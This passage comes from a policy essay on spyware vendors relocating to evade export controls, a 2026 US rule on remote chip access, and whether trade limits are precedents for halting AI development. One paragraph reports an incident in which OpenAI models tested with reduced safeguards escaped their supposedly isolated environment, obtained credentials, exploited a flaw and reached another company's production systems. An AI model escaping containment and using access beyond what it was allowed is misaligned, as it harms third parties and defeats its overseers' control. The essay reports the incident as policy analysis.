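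A vendor that leaves Israel may still depend on American investors, whom the US government can regulate. Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors, up from 11, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample. The report's earlier edition found that most American investors had put their money into Israeli firms.

The data provide much less information about how often vendors move. Individual vendors appear in one to 14 jurisdictions, but a branch abroad may be an ordinary sales office. Messieh writes that "several" vendors have built structures across strategic borders but gives no rate. Name changes are easier to count. The published percentages imply that 26 of the 256 companies and investors in the 2024 edition had changed their names, including seven vendors and 11 holding companies.

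### What the mapping cannot see

The method depends on public records, and Graham and colleagues report that registries in Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands contain little or no useful information. A vendor that wants to avoid scrutiny has good reason to register in such a place, so the data probably omit the moves that matter most to a regulator. The researchers learned about most resellers from leaks or from governments that chose to publish their predecessors' contracts.

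The data can also include companies that have closed, because the researchers assumed a company was still operating if they found no sign that it was active in 2024 and no record that it had closed. They report that all six trends from the first edition, including movement between jurisdictions, stayed roughly constant. That is weak evidence about the effect of recent sanctions, because a vendor that quietly stopped work would still be counted as operating.

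The mapping also does not cover sales volumes or the use of spyware. If a vendor opened an office in Cyprus, the data would show the office but not whether it handled one contract or most of the firm's revenue.

### Did export controls cause the moves?

If export controls were driving vendors out, vendors should move after their government tightens its rules, and to countries that approve the sales it refused. The known cases only partly fit this pattern.

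The timing is a problem for the theory. Israel reportedly cut its list of permitted customer countries in November 2021, but Quadream had set up in Cyprus four years earlier, and Intellexa had also spread through Europe before the cut. Candiru's name changes came between 2016 and 2020, before the United States blacklisted it. Israel was also not an especially strict regulator. Even after the cut, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) criticised Israel's licensing system for giving human rights too little weight.

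The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in December 2024 that teams of Israeli exploit researchers had moved to Barcelona. Israel's tighter export rules may have contributed, since an exporter in Spain applies to Spanish officials for a licence. But Spain also taxes many newly arrived workers at a flat 24 per cent on most of their pay, and Barcelona would appeal to programmers in any industry.

Access to customers explains some moves better than permissive rules do. Quadream said in a court filing that it wanted to sell in the EU, and leaked documents show that Intellexa also used Cyprus to reach the European market. Tax is another plausible motive, because Cyprus and Ireland both taxed company profits at 12.5 per cent during those years. This could explain why a group would place a holding company in either country, but not why Intellexa developed Predator in North Macedonia.

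The supply of skilled labour tends to keep firms where they are. The NSO employees who founded Interionet and Quadream stayed in Israel, where they could recruit people with similar experience. Hacking Team stayed in Italy after losing its export authorisation.

Some firms changed their name or added a company in another country because of exposure or a police investigation. The Israeli vendor Equus became MerlinX after Google publicly identified its spyware in 2017 and the vendor began to lose customers. In 2019 Dilian showed a *Forbes* reporter a van in Cyprus that could hack nearby phones, and Cypriot police opened an investigation. Intellexa added its Greek company the following year.

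The strongest evidence for the theory would be one government refusing a vendor a license and another then licensing it to supply the same customer. None of these cases shows this, but licensing records are too secret for anyone to rule it out. Export controls probably affect where a vendor signs its contracts more than where its engineers live. This is still a serious weakness in the controls, because the country where the vendor signs often decides whether to license the sale.

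Messieh proposes making such changes easier to track. Governments would require licensed vendors to disclose every branch or subsidiary they open or close, and licences would name the employees who did important work on the product. If those employees later applied for a licence in another country, officials there could look up their record. This would work only if governments shared the information and officials in the new country cared about it.

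### What an AI developer would have to move

Like a spyware vendor, an AI developer depends on people and code, but training a leading model also takes equipment that a spyware vendor doesn't need. A firm that starts with a model someone else has published needs much less of that equipment, which makes it more like a spyware vendor.

| | Spyware vendor | Developer training a leading model | Firm adapting a published model |
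|---|---|---|---|
| People | A small team can restart | Usually a much larger team | A small team |
| Code | Easy to copy | Easy to copy | Easy to copy |
| Model weights | Not needed | Easy to copy once trained | Already public |
| Chips | Ordinary computers | Usually tens of thousands of advanced chips | Far fewer advanced chips |
| Power | An office supply | Often more than 100 megawatts | A small part of a data centre |
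| Data centre | A few rented servers | A very large site, owned or rented | Rented space |

Model weights are easy to move, even though they are expensive to produce. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on one large drive, and a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 27 minutes. If inspectors arrive after training has finished, the firm may already have moved the model to another country, even if the data centre is intact.

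Chips and power are much harder to move. A company that smuggles 50,000 chips out of a country still needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and a new site of that size can take years to prepare. But a company can rent chips abroad instead, which a rule that covers only shipments would not prevent.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but those companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. In November 2026, it tried to close this gap with a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

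The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), covers these data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

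Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to rent chips to a Chinese AI developer. The rule applies even if the operator signs the contract with the developer's subsidiary in Singapore, because the ultimate parent is in China. It also applies if the deal goes through a reseller, because the rule covers indirect access. If the operator bought the chips for local customers and took on the Chinese developer later, it would need a licence for the change of use.

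The rule licenses the supply and use of the chips, so it doesn't need to treat each login as an export, which was a legal difficulty with the June order against Anthropic.

A data centre may provide computing up to a limit without a licence under this part of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), added up across the chips. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. At 16 bits, a common format for training, the limit therefore corresponds to

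12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second,

or 7.5 × 10^17. This is roughly the combined peak speed of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. Training might achieve 40 per cent of the peak, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft catalogue, would take more than ten years. Working with 8-bit numbers could halve the time. The limit therefore allows a good deal of ordinary business use but is far too low for training a leading model.

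The rule adds together the computing of data centres that work as a single network. It would cover a developer that rented slightly less than the limit from each of 50 data centres to train one large model, because the developer would have to connect them closely. Splitting the work is more useful for running many copies of a finished model, since the copies don't need to communicate.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers unusually likely to let chips pass to other countries. American-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list, which makes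 it harder for the trade to move to another country.

Washington also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. The United States blacklisted NSO, but Israel faced no comparable threat. The threat may already matter in Southeast Asia. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that days before the rule came out, Malaysia was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region. Countries that lose investment this way may be less willing to help enforce the rule.

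The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the results. Its main weakness, also seen in the spyware trade, is that operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which shell companies in the British Virgin Islands or the United Arab Emirates can make very difficult. A developer could also move its real headquarters out of China. Officials would then have to decide whether the move was genuine, and they would still lack authority over data centres that use only Chinese chips.

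American policy also leaves Chinese developers a more direct route to computing power. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Conditions published in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require recipients to screen out unauthorised remote users. The November rule also provides for case-by-case decisions on data centres, so the amount of computing Chinese companies can rent will depend partly on how many licences Washington grants.

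### Published weights need no relocation

The November rule also removed the American control-list entry for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, in a rule that the government never enforced. Mondaq's *New export control rule regulates global diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes that rule as covering certain advanced "closed-weight" models. Without the entry, the department could still restrict a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June, but it would have to act before the company copied its weights abroad.

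Even the old entry would not have covered a model like GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai has published. A hacking firm in any country can download them, so neither the model nor its developer has to move. The firm needs enough chips to run the model, and perhaps more to train it further on examples of exploits. Both uses can stay well below the November limit, which applies only to firms based in Macau or an embargoed country.

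A firm that uses published model weights could relocate about as easily as a spyware vendor. If one government shut it down, its staff could download the same weights in another country, rent a few servers and continue. Chip controls could still slow anyone trying to train a more capable model, but only until a developer published the weights of one that capable.

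## Whether limits on trade are precedents for a halt in development

Export controls, the Pall Mall texts and the American penalties on vendors mostly deal with hacking tools that already exist. A halt would apply earlier. It would stop the training of more capable AI models, even if nobody planned to sell them. Several proposals for limiting AI cite Wassenaar, but there are good reasons to doubt that a limit on trade is much of a precedent for a limit on development.

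### The case against the comparison

Neither effort stops anyone from developing a hacking capability at home. The Italian vendor needs a licence to sell its spyware abroad, but it can write any number of exploits without one. The human rights campaign behind the 2013 entries called for restrictions on sale and export, according to an account published by Lawfare. Pall Mall's Code mentions development but sets no upper limit on the capability of a state or company.

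A limit on trade would not have covered an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, because the company had not sold or exported anything. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A halt in development would have prevented the break-in if it had begun before those models existed. But Woodward and Rogoyski blame the poor isolation and the reduced safeguards, which OpenAI could have fixed without a halt.

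The objection needs some qualification, because export law can restrict what a laboratory shares with its foreign staff. The American draft of 2015 would have required a licence to explain some exploits to a foreign colleague, and the June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Trade limits can also slow development in the country they target. CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, kept machines and blueprints from the Soviet bloc for that reason, and American chip controls have a similar purpose. But in each case, the governments imposing the limits went on developing the technology themselves.

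The other large gap is that neither effort restricts the tools states build for themselves. A halt could hardly exempt government programmes in the same way. If commercial laboratories stopped while military ones continued, each government would have to assume that its rivals were still building better hacking models, and would have little reason to hold back its own companies.

A halt would also restrain different countries, mainly the United States and China, whereas existing measures mostly burden small foreign vendors and countries that buy their tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run leading models, and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. China has joined neither Wassenaar nor Pall Mall.

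Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, conclude from two decades of cyber diplomacy that it is somewhat easier to get states talking about the use and security of a technology than about controlling innovation on ethical grounds. Supporters of a halt could present it as a security measure, which might help, but a halt would still be a control on innovation.

For these reasons, Wassenaar and Pall Mall are poor evidence that powerful states would accept a halt. They don't show that states would refuse one either, because nobody in either forum asked them to stop developing anything. Arms control provides better evidence, but it is mixed. The biological weapons treaty prohibits development, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined it. But Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, with more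 than 50,000 employees. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned of the programme's scale from defectors.

### What a halt could borrow

Supporters of a halt can reply that governments already have licensing offices, legal definitions and experience of consulting industry to build on. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Bromley and Brockmann's guide, notes that Wassenaar's definition of "technology" could conceivably cover training data and finished models. It suggests adding entries to the control list for particularly sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would help exporters classify their data and models. It also warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

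The definitions would be of limited use in drafting a halt. Terms such as "specially designed" and "vulnerability disclosure" determine whether someone may send an item or an explanation abroad, whereas a halt would need to define a prohibited training run, including whether further training of an old model counts. The numerical parts of the Wassenaar list are more useful, as are the officials who already license chip exports, because most designs for a halt include limits on chips.

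Consultation is also worth copying. Before the rule took effect, the US Commerce Department received 264 comments on its 2015 draft, which identified problems that negotiators had missed. But China does not take part in Wassenaar's regular meetings, so any habits of cooperation formed there exclude the country whose cooperation a halt would most need. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China said they would reopen their own government talks on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026).

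A better argument for the halt is that training a leading model is easier to observe than writing an exploit, which one person can do on a laptop. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The owner has to buy the chips from a few suppliers and arrange the electricity supply, so intelligence agencies have a reasonable chance of noticing.

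That advantage shrinks over time. Better training methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the trend continued during a halt, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. Those 1,600 chips would draw between 2 and 3 megawatts, too little to make a site stand out.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips. Research is much harder to detect. Around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier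 need bigger clusters at some point, and these are easier to find. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated reviews of training code, but considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Hacking ability may be especially hard to limit by halting development. GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of an existing base model, which inspectors could have missed if they were looking only for enormous new training runs.

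### Learning from controls that failed

The drafters of a halt in AI development could learn from Wassenaar's mistakes. Its members defined intrusion software without considering whether a system's owner had given permission, took four years to exempt reports of software flaws, and kept a rule that lets one state block any change. A halt's drafters could decide how to treat defensive work before states sign, and let a majority of members update the technical limits. Agreement on majority voting would be difficult, because the United States and China would both want a veto over rules that affected them so much.

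Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an older failure. During the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. Knowledge of how to write it spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. People usually conclude that export controls work badly on software that can be copied with almost no effort. This is a fairly strong argument for acting during development, since a model that nobody has trained cannot be copied. But it suggests only that a halt would be useful, and governments might still refuse to agree to one.

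Their other example is satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own systems. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, sees the same danger in the American order against Anthropic's models. In a commentary, it argues that misapplied export controls encourage foreign competitors and asks of the capabilities Washington wants to keep from China, "what if China already has them?" A halt that applied equally to everyone would give other countries less reason to build substitutes. But if they saw it as a way to preserve an American lead, they would probably build them anyway, as they did with GPS.

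*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the text of a possible treaty and discusses relevant precedent for each article. Its introduction states that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Likewise, Wassenaar's weaknesses do not prove that a differently designed agreement would fail.

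### How proposals for AI limits use Wassenaar

Wasil and colleagues compared Wassenaar with four other sets of security agreements in 2024 and took most of their positive lessons from the other four. They say nuclear and chemical inspections made compliance easier to check, and suggest that a deal between the United States and China could borrow from the START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites. Such a deal would avoid the gridlock they see in Wassenaar, but it could collapse when relations worsen. Russia stopped allowing START inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

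*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives Wassenaar a larger role. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computing. The system would combine chips that enforce limits themselves, a worldwide chip registry, and controls on chip production and exports. The export controls would follow Wassenaar's structure, with an international council keeping a common list of restricted chips and each state issuing its own licences.

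They also see Wassenaar as a model for the early stage of an agreement, when governments might accept voluntary measures such as identity checks on large cloud customers but not yet a treaty. They acknowledge that Wassenaar has no inspectors, that members apply it unevenly and that China is not a member. They conclude that any similar arrangement for AI "would need to evolve into a much stronger regime" because the incentives to break it would be strong.

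Wassenaar's history gives little reason to expect voluntary measures to become binding. After 30 years it still has no inspectors, and the arrangement it replaced, CoCom, was stricter. Voluntary measures could still provide information about who owns chips, but a plan that depends on their becoming binding needs another precedent.

Neither paper's case study of Wassenaar examines the intrusion-software entries, although they are the part of the list closest to AI hacking. Scher does cite them as the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. The comparison supports only one measure within a halt, keeping AI systems that can do AI research from spreading. The comparison is fair because the 2013 entries also limit transfers. However, they exempt public-domain software, so they offer no model for restricting weights that a developer has published.

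Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how states might relax or leave a cap on training compute. The treaties surveyed range from the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Leaving out Wassenaar seems reasonable, since a cap on training is more like a cap on battleships than a licence to export software. The Pall Mall Process is not among the historical cases used by Finke, by Wasil and colleagues, or by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

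Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) uses the spyware market as a warning about AI controls. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely military ties. The article compares this with spyware vendors that set up subsidiaries abroad, but it attributes those moves to export controls more confidently than the evidence allows. It recommends tracking owners and key staff across the whole market, working with allies, and keeping export controls on leading models. These proposals concern who can use a model, so they would support a halt in development only indirectly.

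### The three compared

The last column of the table assumes a halt that both the United States and China have joined and that covers government laboratories.

| | Wassenaar | Pall Mall | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity limited | Transfers of listed items and information | Making, selling, buying and using commercial tools, through voluntary standards | Training models beyond an agreed point |
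| Number of actors | 42 member states and dozens of vendors | 27 states behind the Code, 14 behind the Industry Guidelines, and about 100 countries that have bought tools | Two leading states and a small number of developers at first, more as training gets cheaper |
| What can be observed | Licence applications, and infections that investigators find later | Published policies, and infections that investigators find later | Very large data centres, but not small experiments |
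| Effect on states' own use | None | Voluntary standards for authorisation and oversight | Agencies keep existing models but get no stronger ones |
| Cost of one defector | Some buyers get the tools anyway, and other vendors lose sales | Much the same | The defector can overtake everyone who stopped |

A halt would be easier to negotiate and monitor than limits on the spyware trade because there are few leading developers. Each developer's participation would also matter more, since even one could do a lot of damage from outside the agreement.

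Suppose the models of A and B can reliably complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, and C is eight months behind. That gap is close to the seven-month American lead over China that Finke assumes. Paris Peace Forum (2026) cites evaluations by national AI security institutes in which the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every four months at the start of 2026. At that rate C is two doublings behind, so its models can reliably complete two-hour tasks.

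A and B stop training stronger models, and C continues. If C keeps improving at the same pace, it catches up after eight months. A year after that, its models can complete 64-hour tasks, while those of A and B are still limited to eight-hour tasks.

C might well go more slowly, because it could no longer learn from new models released by A and B, and their governments could refuse it chips. C is two doublings behind, so it would need 16 months to catch up if each doubling took eight months, as the same institutes had estimated three months earlier. If each took 16 months, it would need 32. C could also go faster if researchers left A and B to join it.

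A company that breaks limits on the spyware trade does less harm to the companies that follow them than a company that breaks a halt in AI development would. If A, B and C sold spyware and only C would supply a repressive government, A and B would lose a sale and the victims would be no safer. But A and B could keep improving their products, and their own governments would be no worse equipped. If the three were AI developers and only C broke a halt, A and B would fall further behind every month, along with the defenders who use their models to find flaws. The longer the halt lasted, the more tempted A and B would be to leave it.

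Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. This is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building, but it may not be enough in this example. Suppose A needs three months to train and test a new model once it is allowed to start. To have the model ready when C draws level in month eight, A's government must give notice at the end of month one. Training would then resume at the end of month five, after a halt of five months.

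C would also be dangerous before it caught up. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If C published its weights, both defenders in the countries of A and B and criminals anywhere could use them.

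How long a halt could last therefore depends heavily on which country C is in. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to building leading models independently. If C were in any other state, two years behind and doubling its models' ability only every 16 months, it would need eight years to catch up. If C were a leading American or Chinese laboratory, it might catch up in less than a year.
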